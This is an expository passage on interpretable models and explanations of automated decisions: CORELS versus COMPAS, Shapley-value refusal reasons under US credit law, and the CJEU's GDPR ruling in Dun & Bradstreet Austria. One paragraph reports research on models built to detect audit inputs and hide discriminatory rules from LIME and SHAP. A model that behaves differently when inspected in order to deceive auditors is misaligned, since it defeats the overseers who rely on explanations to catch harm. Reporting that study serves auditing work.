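If a public model could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, a court would have little reason to use a secret one. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for one in ProPublica's data. They used records of 6,907 people, 46% of whom had faced a new charge within two years of their COMPAS assessment. Their program, CORELS, produces a *rule list*, a series of if-then rules that one reads from the top. The first rule that fits a person gives the prediction. They ran the program ten times on different parts of the data, and this list was typical of seven of the runs:

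1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A woman of 22 with two prior offences does not fit the first rule but fits the second, so the list predicts a new charge. She can see why, and she can check that her age and number of prior offences are correct. She can also see that the prediction would have been different if she had been 23, which her lawyer might reasonably call arbitrary. A sample COMPAS questionnaire asks whether drugs are easy to get in the person's neighbourhood and whether a parent ever went to prison, and she can see that neither affects this prediction.

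### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule added to the list. It was 0.005 here, so an extra rule had to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. In a training set of about 6,200 people, that means about 31 fewer wrong predictions.

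The program had 122 conditions to choose from, such as "aged 18–20 and male". Order matters because only the first matching rule counts. There are about 1.8 million ways to choose three of these conditions in order, and about 211 million ways to choose four. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible for longer lists.

CORELS avoids most of this work by finding a lower limit, or *bound*, on R for all lists that begin with the same rules. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 335 of them. Its R is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. The program then tests a pair of opening rules that already misclassify 345 people. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because the opening rules have already classified those people. Every list that begins with this pair therefore has an R of at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so the program can discard all of them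 at once.

If the opening pair misclassifies only 337 people, its bound is 0.347, which is better than 0.350. But a third rule would add 0.005 and raise the bound to 0.352. The program therefore checks the two-rule list and discards all longer lists that begin with it.

Other bounds rule out more lists. With λ at 0.005, a rule that applies to fewer than 5 of the 1,000 people can't be in the best list, because removing it would lower the penalty for length by more than it could raise the error rate. If two openings use the same conditions in a different order, the program only needs to keep the better one. And if two people have identical features but only one reoffended, any list will be wrong about one of them, so CORELS can count that mistake in advance.

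None of these bounds can discard the best list, so when the program runs out of lists to consider, it can certify that no other list has a lower R. It usually finds the best list within seconds and certifies it within about ten minutes. Older methods add one rule at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that point, and don't measure how far the result is from the best possible. A developer who gets a poor list from one of them doesn't know whether the search failed or the model is too simple, whereas CORELS rules out a failed search. But the certificate covers only the training data and the conditions that the program was given, and does not guarantee good predictions for new defendants.

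### Accuracy compared with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested the lists on people who were not in the program's training data. On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of them. COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, if a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction of reoffending. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test groups, so the two are about equally accurate. Neither is very accurate, since always predicting "no new charge" would have been correct for the 54% of people who had none.

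The rule lists did not use race, but they also had the same racial pattern of errors as COMPAS, with many more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones. Making the model readable did not make it fairer by this measure, but it did make the likely cause easier to see. The lists use age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior crimes than white defendants, on average (4.4 compared with 2.6). A court could then discuss whether it is right to use those features.

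Dressel and Farid (2018) also found that COMPAS gained little from its many inputs. Their paper, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reports that a simple linear formula with two features performed almost as well as COMPAS with its 137. The two features were age and the total number of previous convictions, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* The paper by Dressel and Farid also reports that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did.

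Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result, but on three other datasets the algorithms did better than people. So Dressel and Farid's study is a good reason to doubt that courts need 137 features, but not a good reason to think they would do better without any formula.

Matching COMPAS is not a high standard for an interpretable model, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and a more powerful black box might be more accurate than both. Angelino and colleagues also compared their rule lists with random forests, and the lists were as accurate. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues' additive model was also about as accurate as less readable models. These results all come from tables of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure, where readable models seem to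 lose little or no accuracy.

### Rudin's argument for replacing black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on CORELS, concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model, if one can do the job, instead of trying to explain a black box. Some of her premises are stronger than others.

Rudin first argues that people don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, with cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. The most accurate models they found were simple ones with meaningful features. Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes problem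 that needed a complete black box, although her experience is mainly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often come in tables.

She also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanations match the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is. This is a serious objection to approximations like ProPublica's, but not to every kind of explanation. The statement "With one fewer missed payment, the bank would have approved your loan" can be exactly true of a neural network without reproducing the rest of its calculation, and the bank can check it by running the model again. Rudin replies that such statements aren't enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that matters may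 differ from one person to another.

Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers who publish only the first map give the impression that it explains the model's answer.

Rudin also notes that COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences got the lowest possible score. Judges are supposed to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. A judge who thinks the score already includes the kidnapping will underestimate the danger. Anyone who reads the rule list can see that it doesn't include the current charge.

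Rudin adds that the incentives are wrong, because a mistake in a complicated score may keep someone in prison for extra years while the company that sold the score loses nothing and profits from keeping it secret. She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence a court needs without assuming how the models compare.

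### When many models fit equally well

Rudin's proposal depends on whether an accurate interpretable model exists, and usually nobody knows until they have looked for one. One reason to expect success is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. In symbols, it is every model f for which

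L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here L is a model's error, f* is the best model of the type being considered, and ε is how much accuracy people are willing to lose, for example one percentage point.

If the set of models that predict about equally well is large, it is more likely to include one that a person can read. A large set may explain why such different models do equally well on reoffending. Whether someone faces a new charge depends on much that no questionnaire records, including chance and police work, so many models soon reach the same modest accuracy. If the set is small because only a few complicated models do well, a court or hospital that insists on a readable one will have to accept more mistakes.

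A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for interpretable models. In three of its ten runs, CORELS produced a list with an extra rule, which predicts a new charge for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old man with two prior offences would be low-risk on the first list and high-risk on the second. Both lists are easy to read and would give him a faithful explanation, but neither explanation would include the court's reason for using that list instead of the other.

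The same problem affects attempts to explain a secret model from outside. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention a study that examined all the models that closely approximate COMPAS and identified those that depend most and least on race. Someone who finds only one of these models could draw the wrong conclusion about COMPAS, as Rudin and her colleagues think ProPublica did.

### Replies to Rudin

The argument is weaker for images and text. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks developers can still build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. The concept models for X-rays were one attempt at this, with mixed results. For these tasks, the choice is often between a black box with an imperfect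 explanation and one with no explanation.

Interpretable models can also cost more to build. Someone has to work out which features are meaningful and what form of model people in the field can read, and finding the best model of that form can be a hard computing problem. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no one with the training to do this. She replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model when people's freedom or health is at stake, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the result. But someone would also have to pay to maintain the model, even if it was free to use. The Wisconsin court warned that risk tools need regular checks against changing populations, and this applies just as much to a list based on Florida defendants from 2013 and 2014.

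Companies sometimes argue that publishing a model would let people cheat. This argument is weak if the model uses age and criminal record, which a defendant can't easily change. It is stronger if the model uses a questionnaire about jobs and drug use, but then the problem may be that the score depends on answers nobody can check.

A post-hoc explanation is good enough for some purposes. A developer looking for faults can test whatever a heat map suggests, as the researchers did with the copyright tag. Rudin herself describes a neural network for X-rays that was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. She says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

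A company with something to hide can deliberately produce post-hoc explanations that mislead an auditor. A published rule list leaves less room for this because the auditor can run the rules herself.

A readable model doesn't ensure that people will use it well, as the apartment experiments showed. A judge might trust three clear rules more than their 66.5% accuracy justifies.

Loomis might not have received a shorter sentence under the rule list. If his 12 arrests counted as prior offences, the list would have predicted a new charge whatever his age. But his lawyer would have known that this number was the only reason for the prediction. She could have checked the number, pointed out that the judge had already considered his record, and asked why the court should count it again.

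## A refused loan in the United States: ranking the reasons

A lender in the United States that turns down a loan applicant has to give her its reasons, whereas Loomis never found out how COMPAS had weighed his answers. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress first passed to stop lenders discriminating against women and later extended to race, age, religion and other grounds. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it.

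Under the CFPB's commentary on refusals, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally uses. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. These must be the principal reasons, and they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The explanation must therefore be faithful as well as plausible. A bank would break the law if it blamed "insufficient income" when the applicant had actually lost points on its points card for a missed payment.

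### What the notice has to contain

A lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time.

If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every principal one, even if the applicant can't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of her car. If the lender scores applications first and a loan officer then reviews those that pass, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed.

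In a 2023 circular on how to enforce the law, the CFPB (2024) gave examples of reasons that are too vague. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes her profession affects her future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. The agency added that specific reasons may matter even more because lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. With a specific reason, the applicant at least knows which factor the lender used.

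### The law since 2025

Some lenders may use algorithms too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that these lenders must still give specific reasons.

Under new leadership, the agency withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, kept by the law firm Morgan Lewis, includes both this circular and the one about professions and shops. But the circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own. The Act requires specific reasons, and the commentary on accuracy is still in place, with no exception for complex models. A bank that can't work out why its neural network refused an applicant still owes that person the reasons, although the agency no longer offers guidance stating this.

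A larger change came in April 2026, when the agency published a rule removing the *effects test* from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The regulation had long recognised this test, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that did disproportionate harm to a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Suppose a bank marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and most of those applicants belong to one ethnic minority. Under the test, the bank could be liable unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well.

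Lenders still may not use a neutral-looking criterion as a deliberate stand-in for a protected characteristic, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* by the law firm Cooley. Cooley adds that state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, may still make lenders liable for discriminatory effects regardless of intent. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, lists refusal notices among the parts of Regulation B that the rule leaves untouched.

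The rule may not last, because fair-housing campaigners have asked a federal court to strike it down. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported in August that the case was proceeding on a long schedule. The same newsletter reported that Illinois had passed its own effects standard for credit decisions. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026), 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to such protections.

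The change matters for explanations because refusal notices have two purposes, which the CFPB described in its 2023 circular: they help applicants understand a refusal and improve their credit, and they help prevent and identify discrimination. Under the new federal rule, an applicant whose notice lists her postcode still learns that the bank counted it, but she can do less with that information.

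### Choosing the principal reasons

A model may use dozens of features, many of which may have lowered an applicant's score a little. To choose three or four reasons, the lender has to decide which features lowered the score most, and that depends on whom it compares her with.

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

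The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for her credit card use and 50 for the length of her credit history, at a bank where most people pass easily:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 40 | 70 | 30 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 40 |

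Her main problem is card use if she is compared with people who barely passed, but her short credit history if she is compared with all applicants. The bank may use either comparison, and both describe the points card correctly. With only two factors, the bank could list both, but when it has room for only four out of twenty, the choice of comparison may determine whether she hears about a factor at all.

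Miller's work on contrastive questions helps to decide whether to compare a refused applicant with all applicants or with those who just passed. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her is contrasting herself with approved applicants, and those who just passed are the nearest ones. The group of all applicants includes others the bank refused, so comparing her with the whole group explains why her score is below average, which is not quite what she asked.

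Both comparisons also assume that each factor has its own score, which is not true of a model whose features interact.

### Two defects and one refusal

Suppose a bank lends to people who score 650 or more. Its model gives an applicant 700, or 660 if she uses most of her credit card limit, 680 if she has a short credit history, and 600 if both are true. High card use alone lowers the score by 40 points and a short history alone by 20, but together they lower it by 100. The other 40 points come from the combination, so the effect of each factor depends on whether the other is present.

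An applicant with both defects scores 600, and the bank refuses her. To rank her defects, the bank needs a *feature attribution*, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. The most popular way to calculate one comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a team's winnings among its members when some of them achieve more together than apart. In his solution, members join the team one at a time, and each member's share is the average change in the total when they join, taken over every possible order.

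Here the members are the two defects, high card use and a short history, and the starting point is the applicant with neither. High card use lowers the score by 40 points if it comes first (from 700 to 660) and by 80 if it comes second (from 680 to 600), an average of 60. A short history lowers it by 20 if it comes first and by 60 if it comes second, an average of 40. Card use is therefore the principal reason.

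The general formula for the *Shapley value* of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The value v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The second is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. With two features, each of these probabilities is ½, which gives the averages above.

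This is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the starting score. Here, −60 and −40 make −100.
- Symmetry: if two features make the same difference whatever else is present, they get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two models' scores, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two models.

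Most people would accept these as fair rules for dividing up a refusal, though additivity is more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. The axioms do not determine the starting point, however. In the example, "absent" meant that the applicant had the card use or credit history of someone with neither defect. The bank could choose a different reference case:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Card use | Short history |
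|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defect | 700 | −60 | −40 |
| High card use only | 660 | 0 | −60 |
| Short history only | 680 | −80 | 0 |

Compared with someone who also has high card use, the applicant differs only in her short history, which explains the whole 60-point gap. The principal reason has changed even though the model and the applicant are the same. All three rows satisfy all four axioms.

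A bank can also average over a group of reference applicants. If half of the group have high card use and the rest have neither defect, card use gets −30 and the short history gets −50. The short history ranks first whenever more than a quarter of the group have high card use. A bank could therefore change the principal reason on its notices by updating its reference group, without changing the model.

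### What SHAP does about absent features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a set of methods for calculating or approximating Shapley values for machine-learning models. Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so most of these methods use a shortcut. One works like LIME but weights the altered copies so that the fitted numbers approximate Shapley values. Another, for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to run quickly.

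Absent features are harder to handle. A credit model needs a value for every input, so SHAP must fill in values for the features that are not in S. It can take them from a single reference applicant, as in the example, or from many past applicants, ignoring whether they fit the values that are present. It can also take them only from past applicants who resemble this one in the features that are present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the third way, but several of their approximations treat the features as independent, which amounts to using the second.

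Suppose a model receives an applicant's postcode but ignores it. It gives a score of 660 to people with high card use and 700 to everyone else. Half of the applicants live north of the river and have high card use, and the other half live south of it and have low card use. The average score is 680.

An applicant from the north scores 660, which leaves a gap of −20 to explain. If SHAP fills in card use without regard to postcode, card use gets −20 and the postcode gets zero, which correctly describes the model. If SHAP fills in card use only from people with the same postcode, knowing the postcode alone lowers the expected score to 660. Card use and postcode then get −10 each, so the postcode seems to matter as much as card use even though the model ignores it.

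A lender that listed the postcode on a refusal notice would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. It is therefore safer for these notices to ignore whether the combined values fit together. But the calculation can then pair one person's age with another's credit history and include a score for a 22-year-old who has had credit for 30 years. That score counts towards the average even though it may be meaningless, because the training data included no such person.

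A dishonest lender could exploit the fact that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP test a model mostly on artificial records. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race or sex on real records but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an artificial one. The resulting explanations could show the harmless rule and miss the one that decided real cases.

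### When two methods disagree

Developers can choose from many attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and several based on gradients. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often such methods disagree and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had run into the problem at work. To the interviewees, disagreement mainly meant differences in which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

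The researchers turned these ideas into measures. Suppose one method ranks the top four reasons for a refusal as card use, credit history, income and missed payments, while another ranks them as credit history, card use, missed payments and recent applications. The lists share three of their four features, so their feature agreement is 0.75. No feature has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0. A lender that switched between these methods would replace one of the reasons on the notice and move all the others.

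Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several models and four datasets, including one of German loan applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The data scientists tended to use rules of thumb, such as preferring the method with the better-known theory or the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the one more faithful to the model.

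Gradients and Shapley values can rank features differently without either method being wrong, because a gradient measures sensitivity and a Shapley value measures contribution. They ranked the two pixels in the heat-map example differently for this reason.

If two methods produce different lists of factors and the model scored all of those factors, the lender can pick the list it finds less embarrassing, and the applicant has no way to tell.

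### What an attribution cannot predict

An applicant who reads that she was refused mainly because of her card use will probably conclude that she should pay down her card. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a conclusion is sometimes no better than a guess.

Their result covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference value, which is the efficiency axiom. It is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of the attributions for each model, which extends additivity. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The result also requires that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, one that allows the output to bend up and down in different places. Neural networks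 easily meet this condition.

A model with one feature shows a problem with completeness. Suppose an applicant uses 80% of her card limit and scores 640, while the reference applicant uses 20% and scores 700. A complete method has to attribute −60 to card use, whatever the model does between those points. In one model, the score falls by one point for each extra percentage point of card use, so paying down her card to 70% raises her score to 650 and gets her the loan. In another model, the score falls to 620 at 70% and then climbs back to 640 at 80%, so the same payment lowers her score by 20 points. The attribution is the same in both models, so she can't use it to tell which one scored her.

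With more features, the proof has to show that the other attributions don't reveal the difference, and it uses linearity to do so. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's conclusion as a test with two rates. One is how often the applicant predicts that a change will help when it will, and the other is how often they predict that a change won't help when it won't. Someone who tosses a coin scores 50% on each, for a total of 100%. In the worst case over the models in the class, no test based only on these attributions can exceed that total.

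Despite the theorem, Shapley values still divide the gap correctly according to their axioms. The theorem does not apply to a points card, where the applicant can read off the effect of any change. Nor does it apply to methods that lack one of the two properties, although these may have other faults. Anyone with access to the model can still answer the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. The bank can enter 70% in place of 80% and see what happens, but the applicant usually can't.

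### The case for Shapley values in refusal notices

Supporters of Shapley values can reply that the theorem is about the worst case, and that credit models are rarely that erratic. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, the bank statisticians Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to produce reasons for refusals. They start with models in which each feature has a separate effect, which makes ranking the reasons straightforward, and extend the method to models in which features interact. The method calculates Shapley values against a single reference applicant, as in the example with two defects. It needs only the model's scores, so the bank does not have to estimate how the features are related in the population.

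They also discuss properties that a credit model ought to have, including *monotonicity*. A model is monotonic in card use if higher use never raises the score. The model in which paying down the card lost 20 points breaks this rule, so a bank that enforces it would never face that case. Monotonicity ensures that following the advice to pay down the card won't lower the score, but the score may not rise either. If it were flat between 60% and 90% use, the attribution would again be −60, and paying down the card from 80% to 70% would gain the applicant nothing.

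Merrick and Taly (2020) defend the dependence on a reference case in *The Explanation Game*. They argue that Shapley explanations are contrastive and that people should choose the reference group to suit the question. On this view, the table with three reference applicants shows correct answers to three different questions. This defense is good if the bank chooses the group in advance, for a reason it can state, and uses it for everyone. It is less convincing if the recipient doesn't know which question the bank has answered, and the CFPB's commentary doesn't require the notice to name the comparison group.

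Another reply is that Regulation B requires lenders to say why they refused, not what the applicant should do next. Attributions meet that requirement fairly well, provided that the method names only features the model used and the comparison resembles one of the two in the commentary. However, the CFPB's circular also described the notice as an educational tool that lets people take steps to improve their credit, and an attribution can be a lawful reason without helping them do that.

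### What the applicant can do

An applicant can best use a notice to check the facts behind it. If the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies. She can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days, and she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* explains. If the notice lists missed payments and she has never missed one, she knows to check the payment history in the report.

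The bank must tell the applicant in its notice that the credit bureau can't explain the refusal. If the bank used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her. These factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the bank's decision. According to the CFPB, a lender can't give them in place of its own reasons. The notice may therefore accurately list high card use as a factor that lowered her score and the age of her car as the bank's reason for refusing her.

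Checking whether the bank discriminated is harder. A notice can reveal that the bank used a suspicious factor, but it covers only one applicant, who would need the results of many others to show that a factor works against a protected group. Even then, under the 2026 rule, she would have to rely on another law or show that the bank intended that effect.

She will also want to know how to get the loan next time. In the example with two defects, the notice could list "credit card use" and "length of credit history" and comply with every rule in the commentary. But she would not learn from it how much of her card limit is too much, how long a history is long enough, or, more importantly, that she only has to fix one of the two. The bank lends at 650, and she would score 680 with lower card use or 660 with a longer history. She can only lengthen her history by waiting, but she may be able to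 pay down her card this month. If the bank had compared her with someone who also had high card use, its principal reason would have been the short history, and she might have waited for years.

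## A refused phone contract in Austria: the European right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which calls the customer CK, ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An American lender would have had to give her its main reasons or tell her that she could ask for them. CK had to go to the data protection authority and then through several courts to get reasons, which she sought from Dun & Bradstreet Austria rather than the phone operator.

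She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it has about them. If it makes such automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

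### A good score and a refusal

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that it could withhold the rest of its method as a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court decided that CK could not understand from what she had been told how the company had arrived at her score, and that the company had broken the law.

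The decision was final, but the company told CK nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused because it thought the company had already done enough. She appealed to the city's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), which pointed out that an enforcing authority has no power to question a final court decision. But the court then had difficulty with enforcement itself, because Austrian law requires an enforcement order to state exactly what the company has to do, and the phrase "meaningful information" is too vague for that.

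The court therefore asked a university professor what the company owed her. He thought that it had to disclose at least:

- the personal data that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that had produced her score
- the value that she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different answers receive the same value.

CK could use the ranges to work out, for example, at what age her value would have changed. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true.

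She had good reason to check, because the score the company had disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, yet the operator had concluded from the company's assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court thought it highly likely that the company's information was false. The explanation contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain, whereas unfaithful explanations are usually at least plausible.

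### The dispute over whether the right existed

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, what Article 15 required. Legal scholars had been arguing since 2016 about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all. *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) said that the new law would in effect create one.

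Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding. The European Parliament had proposed including the explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. They also noted that Article 15 uses the same words as the articles on what organisations must tell people before any decision is made. On this reading, CK would have a right to know how Dun & Bradstreet scores people in general (a global explanation), but not why it gave her a particular score (a local explanation).

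Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps the recipient use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that there is such a clear line between the system and the decision, because someone who understands how a model works and knows the inputs can often deduce the result.

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), were more worried that the right would not help people much even if it existed. The right relies on individuals to find and challenge bad decisions, and most people have neither the time nor the expertise. CK's case supports their concern, because she had a final court decision in her favour by 2019 and still had no explanation when the Court of Justice ruled in 2025.

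### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. It reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly contest it, as Article 22 allows. The Court also relied on recital 71, which the sceptics had thought too weak to create a right.

The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, as the rule on accurate reasons does in American credit law. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse the company from explaining it, so a company that uses a neural network must still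 give a short, accurate explanation.

The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, a national court could, for example, find it enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The Court also held that if Dun & Bradstreet had sent the operator a different profile from the one it disclosed to CK, she had a right to see the profile it sent, because it was personal data about her. The company would also have to explain why the two scores differed and how it arrived at the one it sent.

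The Court neither adopted the expert's list nor ruled it out. It objected to a company giving a customer a complex formula without explaining it. If Dun & Bradstreet really gave a few facts equal weight, the formula might be short enough to print like the bank's points card. With a sentence or two of explanation, it would probably be the best answer CK could get.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice confirmed that she can check whether the data about her are correct, but it did not say that the company must give her the means to check whether the explanation matches the calculation. She has a right to a faithful explanation but may have to rely on someone else to verify it.

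### Trade secrets

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The Court decided that a national law can't settle the matter in advance.

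Loomis would have been better off under this procedure. The Wisconsin courts never saw how COMPAS weighed his answers, whereas a European court could demand the method and compare it with the company's explanation. But the court needs people who can understand the method, and the Vienna court had to appoint a professor even to find out what to ask for.

### After the judgment

The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK's case therefore went back to Vienna, and it is unclear what the court there has ordered since. Other Austrian cases give a better idea of what the judgment changed.

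Austria's data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial services about the judgment within two weeks (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another person's complaint from December 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), the credit agency had claimed to have no score for this person, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness". The court gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring. It rejected the agency's trade secret argument because the agency had never specified the secrets or submitted them for review, despite the court's repeated requests. The article does not name the agency, but it is probably the one in CK's case, because the agency in each case merged with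 another company on 29 September 2021.

In September 2025 the data protection authority went further in a case against another agency, KSV1870. It banned the agency from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions unless he consents, according to *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, by datenschutz notizen. The privacy group noyb (2025) has published a redacted decision, apparently from the same case. According to the decision, the agency should have told him about the automated decision-making and its logic before he asked, and did not inform him properly when he did.

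More recently, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, limited who can use the right. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain it. A lower court sided with him because companies commonly rely on such scores when they decide how a customer may pay. The supreme court overturned that ruling in June 2026. It held that a court must first establish that someone made a concrete decision about him, that the score played a decisive part in it, and that the decision did affect him significantly, not just that it could have.

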